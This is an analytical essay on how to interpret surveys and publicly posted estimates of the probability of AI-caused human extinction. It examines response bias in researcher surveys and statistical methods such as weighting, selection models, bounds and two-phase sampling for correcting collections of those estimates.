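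They then looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women responded at 66% of the overall rate, researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%.

These differences could bias the result in either direction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Katja Grace reports that respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so more responses from them would have raised the result. More responses from industry researchers might have lowered it, since industry staff in Field's survey were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. Grace reports that the median was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents.

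Comparisons like these can't show whether worried people were more likely to respond than calm people of the same age, country and employer. Grace's best evidence on that point is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Worry about AI probably didn't draw them to the survey, because they had hardly considered its impact. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the subject.

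This is good evidence that committed safety researchers didn't produce the 5% median, but weaker evidence against the possibility that researchers who find the whole subject silly didn't respond.

### Thomas Dietterich's refusal and other objections

At least one prominent researcher refused to take part because of the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would ever exist, and thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

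That objection applies to the question with five outcomes. The three direct questions about extinction don't include the assumption, and more people gave at least 10% on those than on the five-outcome question. Dropping the assumption would therefore not have made the survey's results less alarming. Dietterich also complained that the questions were about how much to worry, when researchers should be carefully analysing each risk. The survey results can't be used to answer that complaint, because respondents didn't have to justify their numbers.

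If many researchers refused for Dietterich's reasons, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. Grace and colleagues counted 492 people who opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them left because they disapproved of it and would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, including them would have lowered the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, and the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 32%. The median would have been just under 5%.

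Most of the 492 probably had more ordinary reasons. AI Impacts points out that people could see only three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and that only the third page mentioned human extinction. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so the later questions about extinction evidently drove few of them away.

People who never opened the survey are harder to assess. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part, and only 12 did. Two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have. One was concerned that it would help campaigns to slow AI progress, and the other that it would draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Both sound more like sceptics than people worried about AI doom, but two people are too few to show how common such refusals are.

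Scientific American also quoted critics with other complaints. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But answers were no lower when the question named loss of control as the cause. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email her with more work. She suspected that the people who did reply would be more junior. The citation figures support her suspicion, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

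Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey would therefore have missed researchers who publish only at those conferences, even if everyone invited had responded.

Some critics distrust the survey because groups linked to effective altruism paid for it. Grace replies that her team has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work is easy to find, and that much of the funding went to respondents as payment, to reduce bias. The critics have a better argument about the choice of questions, since the organisers could have chosen alarming ones because they found them important, without trying to please anyone.

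### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities at all, because treating them as forecasters hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from researchers with AI papers on a preprint server. They offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses.

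The two teams disagree about how many people answered. O’Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures are defensible because they count different things:

| Share of invited researchers who | University College London, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 17.7% |
| Finished it | 5.3% | 14.4% |
| Are in the published results | 4.3% | 15.0% |

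The published AI Impacts results include people who answered some questions without finishing. On any of these measures, AI Impacts had at least twice the London team's response rate, but the London team invited a much broader group, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. About 11% of respondents named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named the problem of aligning AI with human values and keeping it under control.

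This 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk in answer to an open question, which shows what comes to mind first. It is neither a probability of doom nor the share of researchers who think doom is reasonably likely. Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 10% but are certain that AI will spread false information. If they all name misinformation as their main worry, nobody will have named existential risk, although their median p(doom) is 10%.

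Answers to the AI Impacts survey followed a similar pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Many of the same people gave extinction at least a 10% chance. The two surveys are therefore compatible, even though a headline about one could seem to refute the other.

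Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the London team's survey answers as evidence of how researchers currently perceive risk, not as a forecast. The answers show that existential risk takes up a much larger share of public argument than of researchers' main worries.

Researchers also seem less worried about AI overall than the public. In the London survey, 9% of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. But someone can think AI is good on balance and still give it a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe.

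Agree-or-disagree questions have a similar problem. Respondents to Field's survey leaned slightly towards calling catastrophic risks overstated, but 78% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Two journalists could each report one of these results accurately and give readers opposite impressions.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Grace and colleagues report its medians as 3% among AI experts, 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally.

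The groups were small, so some of these medians are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts runs from about 0.5% to 10%, which includes the AI Impacts medians. The superforecasters' interval runs from 0.1% to 0.75%, so chance probably doesn't explain their much lower estimate. All these figures cover only extinction, while AI Impacts also asked about permanent disempowerment.

The tournament's organisers also found that the form of a question can greatly change the answers of people who aren't used to very small probabilities. They showed some college graduates the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way.

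If the same thing happened with AI researchers, their 5% might stand for a tiny probability. AI Impacts doubts it, because a researcher who believed 0.0001% and wanted to type a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with small probabilities, also gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the others. These arguments are reasonable, but Grace and colleagues didn't test the alternative format on their own respondents.

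### Surveys from before 2026

The probabilities from these surveys predate the AI advances of 2026, since the tournament dates from 2022 and the AI Impacts answers from 2023. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics. AI has since solved such problems, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) refers to mathematicians' fears for their profession.

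Researchers who were that surprised may have changed their p(doom), but earlier surprises had little effect. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. Grace and colleagues invited authors from more venues in 2023, but those from the two original venues gave answers similar to everyone else's.

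The results of the next AI Impacts survey, which its organisers ran in 2024, would help. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). They don't seem to have appeared yet, and Kauk used the 2023 answers when he wanted a human benchmark for language models in November 2026.

Most newer research measures something other than the probability of doom. For MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), researchers had 272 specialists from 37 countries rank AI risks by priority. Such a ranking can show which risks the specialists consider most urgent, but not how likely they think any of them is.

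*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This looks like a change from earlier surveys. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 27% said the current speed and 39% said faster progress. In the London survey a year later, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it (Tech Brew, 2025).

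But these questions differ, because someone can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting it to slow down. The apparent shift in opinion could also reflect whom the 2026 survey's organisers invited, how many answered and what options they had. As with the July letter, wanting AI development to slow down doesn't imply a high p(doom).

Events can make a survey out of date within months. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a 2026 survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that several incidents involving loss of control of frontier models happened after the survey closed, and was sure they would have affected the answers.

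### A Harvard audience

Self-selection can affect surveys of researchers, but it can be much stronger among people who choose to attend an event about AI doom. Kestin and Soares matched 89 people across polls taken before and after the Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. The group's mean probability was 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% after it, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore existed before the talk.

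The two polls also differed in respondents' profession, date, wording and answer format, but another of Kestin and Soares' questions allows a more direct comparison. They asked, in exactly the same words as earlier polls, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

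These figures give a rough idea of how strong the selection might have been. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people at a university agree with the statement and 600 don't. If 10% of those who agree attend a talk and only 0.5% of the others do, the audience will contain 40 people who agree and three who don't, or 93% agreement. People who agree are 20 times as likely to attend. If 70% of the university agreed, as the voters did, a ratio of about six would produce the same 93%.

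Both ratios are rough estimates, because few respondents were undergraduates, some people in the audience skipped the survey, and opinion may have changed since the earlier polls. But even the smaller ratio is far above the difference in response rates that would cast doubt on the AI Impacts median.

Knowledge of AI risk doesn't seem to explain the audience's views, since people who had read a lot about it arrived with much the same estimates as those who had read little. This would make sense if people came because they were already worried, whether or not they knew the arguments.

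Kestin and Soares add that career choice could affect surveys of AI researchers in the other direction. People who think AI is extremely dangerous may decide not to build it, which would leave AI researchers less worried than equally informed people outside the field. If so, even a survey that every researcher answered would miss the people who stayed out.

### How large the gap is

Company staff have posted numbers well above the survey medians. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't coordinate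 a slowdown.

| Who | Date of answer | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveys and polls** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 1,321 published AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk | March 2026 | The same, with AI companies largely unimpeded | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
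| **Posted estimates** | | | |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | – | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | – | Extinction, if somebody builds superintelligence | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
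| Wikipedia's table, counting ranges at their midpoints | Various | Various | Median 20%, mean 36% |

Wikipedia's median is four times the AI researchers' median, and its mean is a little over twice theirs. Differences in wording could account for much of the gap. Grace and colleagues' medians ranged from 5% to 10% depending on the question, so wording alone can double the median, and another doubling would reach Wikipedia's 20%. But differences in wording could also make the gap look smaller than it is. Hubinger and Nanda gave probabilities for extinction alone, and would presumably have given higher ones if they had included permanent disempowerment, as the researchers did.

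The effect of the date is the hardest to judge. If researchers' median has risen to 20% since 2023, the gap with Wikipedia's table has closed. That would be a fourfold rise in three years, after no change in the previous seven. But AI has advanced much more in the last three years, so the earlier stability is a weak guide. The recent entries in Wikipedia's table don't show a clear rise. Their median is 15%, slightly below that of the whole table.

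Differences in population could explain the whole gap. In the 2020 and 2021 surveys of people working on AI risk, where nobody had to post under their own name, medians ranged from 10% to 30%. A list made up mostly of such people could have a median of 20% even if they were all equally likely to post. But Wikipedia's table also includes people from outside AI, and without them its median is 50%, ten times the survey figure. Counting safety researchers instead of AI researchers probably wouldn't fully explain that larger gap, at least if safety researchers' views are still close to those of 2021.

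## Correcting the estimates already posted

A few simple rules can stop repetition, unequal attention and mixed-up definitions from distorting a collection of posted estimates. They can't correct for the people who never post. Survey researchers have statistical methods for that problem, but each one needs information about those people that the posts don't contain.

### Repairs that need no model

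A compiler should decide whose opinion to measure before looking at any numbers. Removing eight people from outside AI and computing moved the median of Wikipedia's table from 20% to 50%, so someone who chose afterwards could pick the answer they preferred. The same goes for the other rules:

- Count each person once, however often they post.
- Ignore views, likes and follower counts.
- Keep each person's latest estimate, and date it by when they gave it, not by when an editor looked it up.
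- Keep different events apart. A new estimate for the next ten years doesn't replace an old one with no deadline, and Paul Christiano's 11% and 46% belong in separate columns.
- Mark borrowed estimates, such as the one Elon Musk took from Geoffrey Hinton, and don't count them as independent.
- Record people who refused to give a number or answered in words.

A compiler can handle ranges by calculating the result twice, once with the low ends and once with the high ends, as with the medians of Wikipedia's table. If five people say 2%, 5%, "over 10%", "10–20%" and 60%, the mean is between 17.4% and 37.4%, because "over 10%" could mean anything up to 100%. The median is between 10% and 20%.

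In the first invented population of 1,000 experts, the more worried experts posted more often and alarming posts got more attention, so the average estimate readers saw was 47.7%. Counting each person once and ignoring views lowers the average to 24.1%. That is still 15.9 points above the experts' true mean of 8.2%, and all of the remaining error is due to who posted.

### Weighting groups to their true size

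Post-stratification corrects for groups that post at different rates. The analyst divides the target population into cells, such as senior academics or junior safety researchers at AI companies, and averages the posts from each cell. The corrected mean is

Σ *Nⱼ* *ȳⱼ* / Σ *Nⱼ*,

where *Nⱼ* is the number of people in cell *j* and *ȳⱼ* is the average of its posts. An analyst can usually look up a poster's employer, field and seniority. The number of people in each cell is harder to find, because it includes everyone who never posted.

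The method assumes that the people who post are typical of their cell. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 invented experts are safety researchers, 80 with a credence of 20% and 20 with a credence of 60%. If posting rates depend only on credence, as before, the safety researchers write 14 posts averaging 37.14%, and the other 900 experts write 39 averaging 19.46%. The corrected mean is 0.1 × 37.14 + 0.9 × 19.46, or 21.2%. This correction removes less than a fifth of the error, because the most worried people in each group are still the most likely to post.

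Weighting can make the error larger. If 30 typical safety researchers post an average of 28%, and ten unusually worried people from the other group post an average of 40%, the plain average is 31%. Weighting raises it to 38.8%, because those ten now represent 900 people who are typically less worried.

Cells work much better when they are defined by something close to the belief itself. Suppose the analyst knew that 200 of the 1,000 experts put the risk at 20% or more. The 30 posts from that group average 40% and the other 23 average 3.4%, so the corrected mean is 10.7%. That is fairly close to 8.2%, but the analyst could only have learned the 200 figure from a survey of the experts' beliefs, and could then have used that survey directly.

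### Weighting each post by how rare it is

Inverse-probability weighting gives each post a weight of one divided by the probability that its author would post. An expert who had a 2% chance of posting stands for 50 people, and one who had a 30% chance stands for about three. If *xᵢ* is person *i*'s estimate and *πᵢ* is that person's probability of posting, the corrected mean is

Σ (*xᵢ* / *πᵢ*) / Σ (1 / *πᵢ*),

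summing over everyone who posted. Only the ratios between the probabilities matter. The table applies the formula to the 53 posts, first with the true ratios and then with a guess that understates the differences.

| Credence | Posts | True relative posting rate | Weighted posts | Guessed relative posting rate | Weighted posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5% | 14 | 2 | 7 | 1.5 | 9.3 |
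| 20% | 15 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 60% | 15 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 1.9 |
| **Mean** | **24.1%** | | **8.2%** | | **10.6%** |

Correcting with the true posting rates recovers the true mean, and correcting with the guessed rates removes most of the error. So a rough correction in the right direction can be much better than none. But if worried people were less likely to post, the same guess would increase the error.

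An analyst normally has to estimate how likely each person was to post a p(doom). *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains that survey designers know each person's chance of being included in a random sample, but not in a sample of volunteers. The usual solution is to compare the volunteers with a random sample of the same population. The random sample needs data on people's traits, but not on their opinions. For p(doom), an analyst could draw names at random from a list of AI researchers and look up where they work and how senior they are.

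One assumption behind this approach, set out in *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), is that answers are missing at random, meaning that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to take part whatever they believe. This is doubtful for p(doom). Newer methods, such as the one in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024), relax the assumption by letting a person's chance of taking part depend on the answer as well as on recorded traits. The analyst then has to assume a mathematical form for both the participation rates and the answers, and the result is only as reliable as those assumptions.

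The correction also assumes that every expert had some chance of posting an estimate. Suppose another 500 experts put the probability at 0.1% and found the subject too silly to mention. The mean for all 1,500 would be 5.5%, but the corrected figure would still be 8.2%, because no post could represent the missing group.

Weighting also doesn't correct for people posting a different probability from the one they believe. If every poster added five points for effect, weighting with the true posting rates would give a mean of 13.2%, which is five points too high.

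A survey could supply rough posting rates for real lists. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 47% of researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. If 75% of the researchers on some list gave at least 10%, researchers with estimates that high would be about 3.4 times as likely to be listed as those with lower ones. This assumes that the survey was accurate, that opinion hasn't changed since and that everyone on the list meant the same event as the survey's respondents.

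### Xbox players and vaccinated Americans

Weighting has worked on some very unrepresentative samples. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used answers from Xbox players during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Of the 345,858 participants, 93% were male and 65% were under 30, compared with 47% and 19% of voters. Their unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

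Wang and colleagues sorted the players by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which made 176,256 cells. There were only about two players per cell, too few for simple averages to be useful, so they used a regression model that estimated each cell partly from similar ones. The estimate for a cell with few older women, for example, also used data from other women and other older people. They then weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. On the day before the election, their adjusted estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points.

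They did this analysis after the election, so knowing who won could have influenced them. They used the 2008 exit polls rather than the 2012 ones to show that the method could have worked in real time. It also helped that a person's party and previous vote predict their next vote very well, and that exit polls had measured both.

Using the same data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded, and little came from people changing their minds. A rise in the average posted p(doom) after an alarming news story could likewise come from a change in who chooses to post.

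The US vaccination surveys of 2021 show how weighting can fail. Bradley and colleagues examined the Facebook survey, which overestimated vaccination by 17 points by May, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which had about 75,000 responses per wave and overestimated it by 14 points. The Facebook survey's weights covered age and gender but not education or race. In late March, people with a high-school education or less made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults. They were less likely to be vaccinated, so their underrepresentation explains part of the error.

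Failing to weight by education and race can't explain all of the error, because the Census Bureau did weight by both. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and rural residence also mattered. Neither large survey recorded people's party, and the Census Bureau can't legally ask about it.

How a survey recruited people seems to have mattered more than how it was weighted. The Axios-Ipsos survey, which recruited by post, was smaller and more accurate than the Facebook survey. Bradley and colleagues reweighted it using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. Its estimate for late March was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey.

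Vaccination surveys in other countries had similar problems. In India, a weighted survey with about 25,000 responses at a time overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. A survey about a tenth of that size was 14 points too high. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points for adults under 60. Seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated vaccination, while most of the later ones overestimated it. A correction based on the early surveys would have made many of the later ones less accurate.

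Posted p(doom) estimates are much more like the vaccination surveys than the Xbox polls. AI researchers have no record comparable to a previous vote, and nobody knows how many people belong in each cell. There are also far too few estimates. Dividing people by four types of employer, three fields and three levels of seniority would make 36 cells, and Wikipedia's table has only 37 usable entries, about one per cell.

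The posts are in one way a worse sample than the vaccination surveys, because Facebook and the Census Bureau invited people to take part, while people who post a p(doom) usually chose the subject themselves.

### Modelling the decision to post

The economist James Heckman's selection model, from 1979, allows for unmeasured reasons why people both hold a belief and state it. It has two equations:

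- credence = *a* + *bx* + *V*
- a person posts if *c* + *gz* + *ε* is at least zero

Here *x* stands for traits that predict belief, such as field, and *z* for traits that predict posting. *V* and *ε* are everything else that affects each. If growing up on science fiction makes someone both more worried and more talkative, it raises *V* and *ε* together. Among people who post, the average credence for given traits is then

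*a* + *bx* + *kλ*,

where *k* is the covariance of *V* and *ε*, and *λ* is larger for people who were unlikely to post. More exactly, *λ* = *φ*(*c* + *gz*) / *Φ*(*c* + *gz*), where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and *Φ* is the area to its left. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) describes Heckman's procedure. The analyst first uses everyone's traits, including those of people who didn't post, to estimate the chance of posting. The analyst then calculates *λ* for each poster and includes it in a regression of the posted estimates. The term *kλ* absorbs the selection effect, so leaving it out gives the corrected average.

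To work well, the model needs a variable in *z* that affects whether people post but not what they believe. *Double machine learning for sample selection models* (2020) says that a correction generally requires such a variable when unmeasured factors influence who is observed. Such a variable is hard to find for p(doom). A company's press policy affects whether its employees post, but how worried people are may affect where they choose to work. Having an account on X makes posting easier, but people with accounts also read warnings and jokes about doom, which may change what they believe.

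Ideally, a lottery would decide which experts are asked for their estimates. Suppose a conference drew lots to put half of the 1,000 experts on panels where the host asked everyone for a p(doom). Among the panelists, 40% of those whose p(doom) is 1% answer, as do 50% of those at 5%, 60% of those at 20% and 80% of those at 60%. Their answers average 10.8%, compared with 24.1% for posts from the other half. The lottery can't have changed what anyone already believed, so the gap must come from who answered.

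Heckman's formula can use this gap to estimate what the average would be if everyone answered. *λ* is 2.04 for the experts who weren't on panels, 5.3% of whom posted, and 0.82 for the panellists, 48.5% of whom answered. The average falls by 13.3 points as *λ* falls by 1.22. Extending that line to *λ* = 0, where everyone answers, gives a mean of 1.8%, but the true mean is 8.2%. The formula overcorrects because it is based on a bell curve of beliefs, while most of these experts put the probability at 1% or 5% and a few put it at 60%. An analyst could choose a more suitable curve, but would have to guess how beliefs are distributed among people who never answered.

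Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, show that some questions can be answered without assuming a bell curve or having a special variable. Their method needs at least one continuous trait, such as age, and a selection process that is nonlinear in a suitable way. They used it to estimate wage gaps between groups of American workers. The method can't separate the baseline level, *a* in the equation above, from the selection bias, so it might show how much more worried safety researchers are than academics, but it couldn't recover either group's average p(doom).

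How much the correction matters also depends on the question. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applied a related model to the 2024 American National Election Study. The correction substantially changed the estimates for life satisfaction but hardly changed those for how people thought the economy had been doing. Evidence that AI researchers answer surveys about job losses without much bias would therefore be little help in judging the bias in their posts on extinction.

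### Assuming nothing about the silent

The economist Charles Manski's approach is to work out what the data imply without any assumption about the people who didn't answer. If a share *r* of the population posted and their mean is *m*, the population mean must lie between

*rm* and *rm* + (1 − *r*).

The lower limit is the mean if all the silent experts are at 0%, and the upper limit is the mean if they are all at 100%. For the invented experts, *r* is 0.053 and *m* is 24.1%, so the mean lies between 1.3% and 96%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the corresponding limits for the median. Here they are 0% and 100%, because more than half of the experts are silent.

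The limits for real posts would be wider still. Even if all 37 usable entries in Wikipedia's table came from the roughly 21,800 researchers on Grace and colleagues' list, the entries' mean of 36% would only narrow the whole group's mean to between 0.06% and 99.9%.

The posts still show that at least 15 of the invented experts put the risk at 60%, provided those people were honest. That is enough to disprove the claim that no serious expert is very worried, whatever the others believe.

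Election polls look almost as uninformative by this standard. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-2024 in which 1.4% of the voters contacted responded. The usual calculation gives Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the result is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Weighting by age or education can't narrow that range unless the pollster knows something about how non-respondents in each group would vote.

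Statisticians suggested a similarly cautious approach in 1954, but one of them, William Cochran, later said that the possible errors it produced were too large to be useful. His complaint is reasonable, since nobody thinks all the silent experts are certain of doom. Dominitz and Manski respond by adding explicit assumptions. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents favoured Trump, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If Trump's support was up to 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

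The same step helps with the invented experts. If the silent ones' average credence is between 1% and 20%, the overall mean is between 2.2% and 20.2%. That range comes almost entirely from the assumption about the silent experts.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give more precise but less believable conclusions. He thinks that when researchers have simply collected whatever data exist, it is rarely credible to assume that the missing answers resemble the observed ones. Anyone who averages posted p(doom) estimates to measure expert opinion is assuming that experts who haven't posted one would give similar estimates.

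### Reporting a range of assumptions

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different assumptions and reports all the results. For posted estimates, a natural assumption to vary is how many times as likely the most worried people are to post as the least worried. The table varies this ratio for the 53 posts, assuming that the posting rate rises by the same factor at each step between estimates of 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

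| Posting rate at 60%, relative to the rate at 1% | Corrected mean | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 32.6% | 20% |
| Equal | 24.1% | 20% |
| 3 times | 16.2% | 5% |
| 8 times | 10.7% | 5% |
| 15 times | 8.1% | 5% |
| 30 times | 6.0% | 1% |

A fair report could say, "The posts average 24%. If the most worried experts were between three and fifteen times as likely to post as the least worried, the average among all experts was between 8% and 16%." Someone who thinks worried experts are less likely to post can use the first row. The range doesn't account for experts who would never post, or for people who post a number they don't believe.

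*Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) suggests asking how strong the selection must be to change the result by a given amount. The mean of the invented experts would be below 10% only if the most worried were more than about nine times as likely to post as the least worried. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

An assumption about selection is more useful when people can judge whether it is realistic. Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, studied a method that measures selection on an abstract scale from 0 to 1. When they converted the scale into how strongly people's answers affected their odds of responding, values above 0.5 often implied unrealistic behaviour. An analyst who reported results for the whole scale would therefore include many that hardly anyone would believe.

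Anyone can do a simpler version for Wikipedia's table. Its median is 20% when ranges count at their midpoints, so at least half of the usable entries are 20% or higher. Suppose exactly half are. If people with estimates that high are as likely as others to get into the table, they make up half of the group it is meant to represent. If they are three times as likely, they make up 25%, and if nine times as likely, 10%. If they are only a third as likely, perhaps because their employers discourage them from speaking, they make up 75%.

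## Collecting estimates so that silence is counted

Researchers who collect p(doom) estimates from public posts can't tell how many people said nothing. If they start with a list of everyone in the target population, they can count the people who haven't posted and ask some of them for their estimates. Nobody seems to have done this for p(doom).

### Starting from a roster

Grace and colleagues compiled a list of about 21,800 authors that would make a good roster of published AI researchers. Searching for everyone's public statements would take one person more than five years at half an hour per researcher. Searching for those of a random sample of 1,000 would take about three months.

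The searchers should look in the same places for everyone, including social media, blogs, interviews and podcasts. They also need more search terms than "p(doom)", because people who think the idea is silly may never use the term. They then give each person one or more codes:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A percentage, range or odds | Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" within the next decade |
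| Words only | A view of the risk without a number | Paul Christiano's "meaningful risk", as Semafor quoted him |
| Refusal | Declines to give a probability | Yann LeCun, who calls any estimate a wild guess |
| Nothing | The search found no statement | Probably most AI researchers |

Some people need two codes, such as LeCun, who refuses to give a number but has described the risk in words, and Christiano, who has given both numbers and words. The searchers should record the date of each statement, the event it refers to, any deadline, and whether the person volunteered it or was answering an interviewer. If most numbers come from interviews, whose numbers become public depends much on whom interviewers ask.

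Two people should code each statement separately, ideally without seeing who made it, because a coder who knows that Hinton is worried may read an ambiguous sentence as a warning. According to Responsible AI UK, the London team that asked researchers about their main worries tried automated methods on the written answers but found that repeated hand coding captured the range of issues better. A language model could now do much of the searching, but a person should check each quotation against the original, because compilers have often credited people with numbers they never gave.

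"Nothing" means only that the searchers found nothing. They could estimate how much they miss by having someone else repeat the search for 50 of the people.

### Asking some of the people who said nothing

A roster shows how many people are silent, but not what they believe. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz with a solution in 1946, which statisticians call two-phase sampling. The researcher takes a random sample of the people who didn't respond, makes a much greater effort to get answers from them, and then combines the two groups in proportion to their real sizes:

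combined mean = (*n*₁*ȳ*₁ + *n*₀*ȳ*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀).

Here *n*₁ is the number of people who responded at first, and *ȳ*₁ is their average. The number who did not respond at first is *n*₀, and *ȳ*₀ is the average in the sample of those people.

In the first invented population, the 53 experts who posted a probability gave an average of 24.1%, while the 947 who stayed silent hold an average of 7.3%. If researchers pick 100 of the silent experts at random and all of them answer, the expected combined mean is (53 × 24.1 + 947 × 7.3) / 1,000, or 8.2%, which is the true mean.

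Credences among the silent experts have a standard deviation of 12.1 points, so the standard error of the combined mean is 0.947 × 12.1 / √100, or about 1.1 points. Much of that error comes from the few experts at 60%. A sample of 100 would typically include about four of them, and including two or six instead would move the estimate by about a point.

Averaging the 100 answers and the 53 posts together would give 13.1%, but that would give posters too much weight, because they would make up a third of the data but only a twentieth of the population.

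Herbert Smith's *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (2009) describes a large test of the method. Researchers mailed a questionnaire to about 165,000 nurses in California and Pennsylvania, and 27% responded in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers then chose 1,300 of the nurses who hadn't responded at random, offered them money and sent them a shorter questionnaire, and 91% responded.

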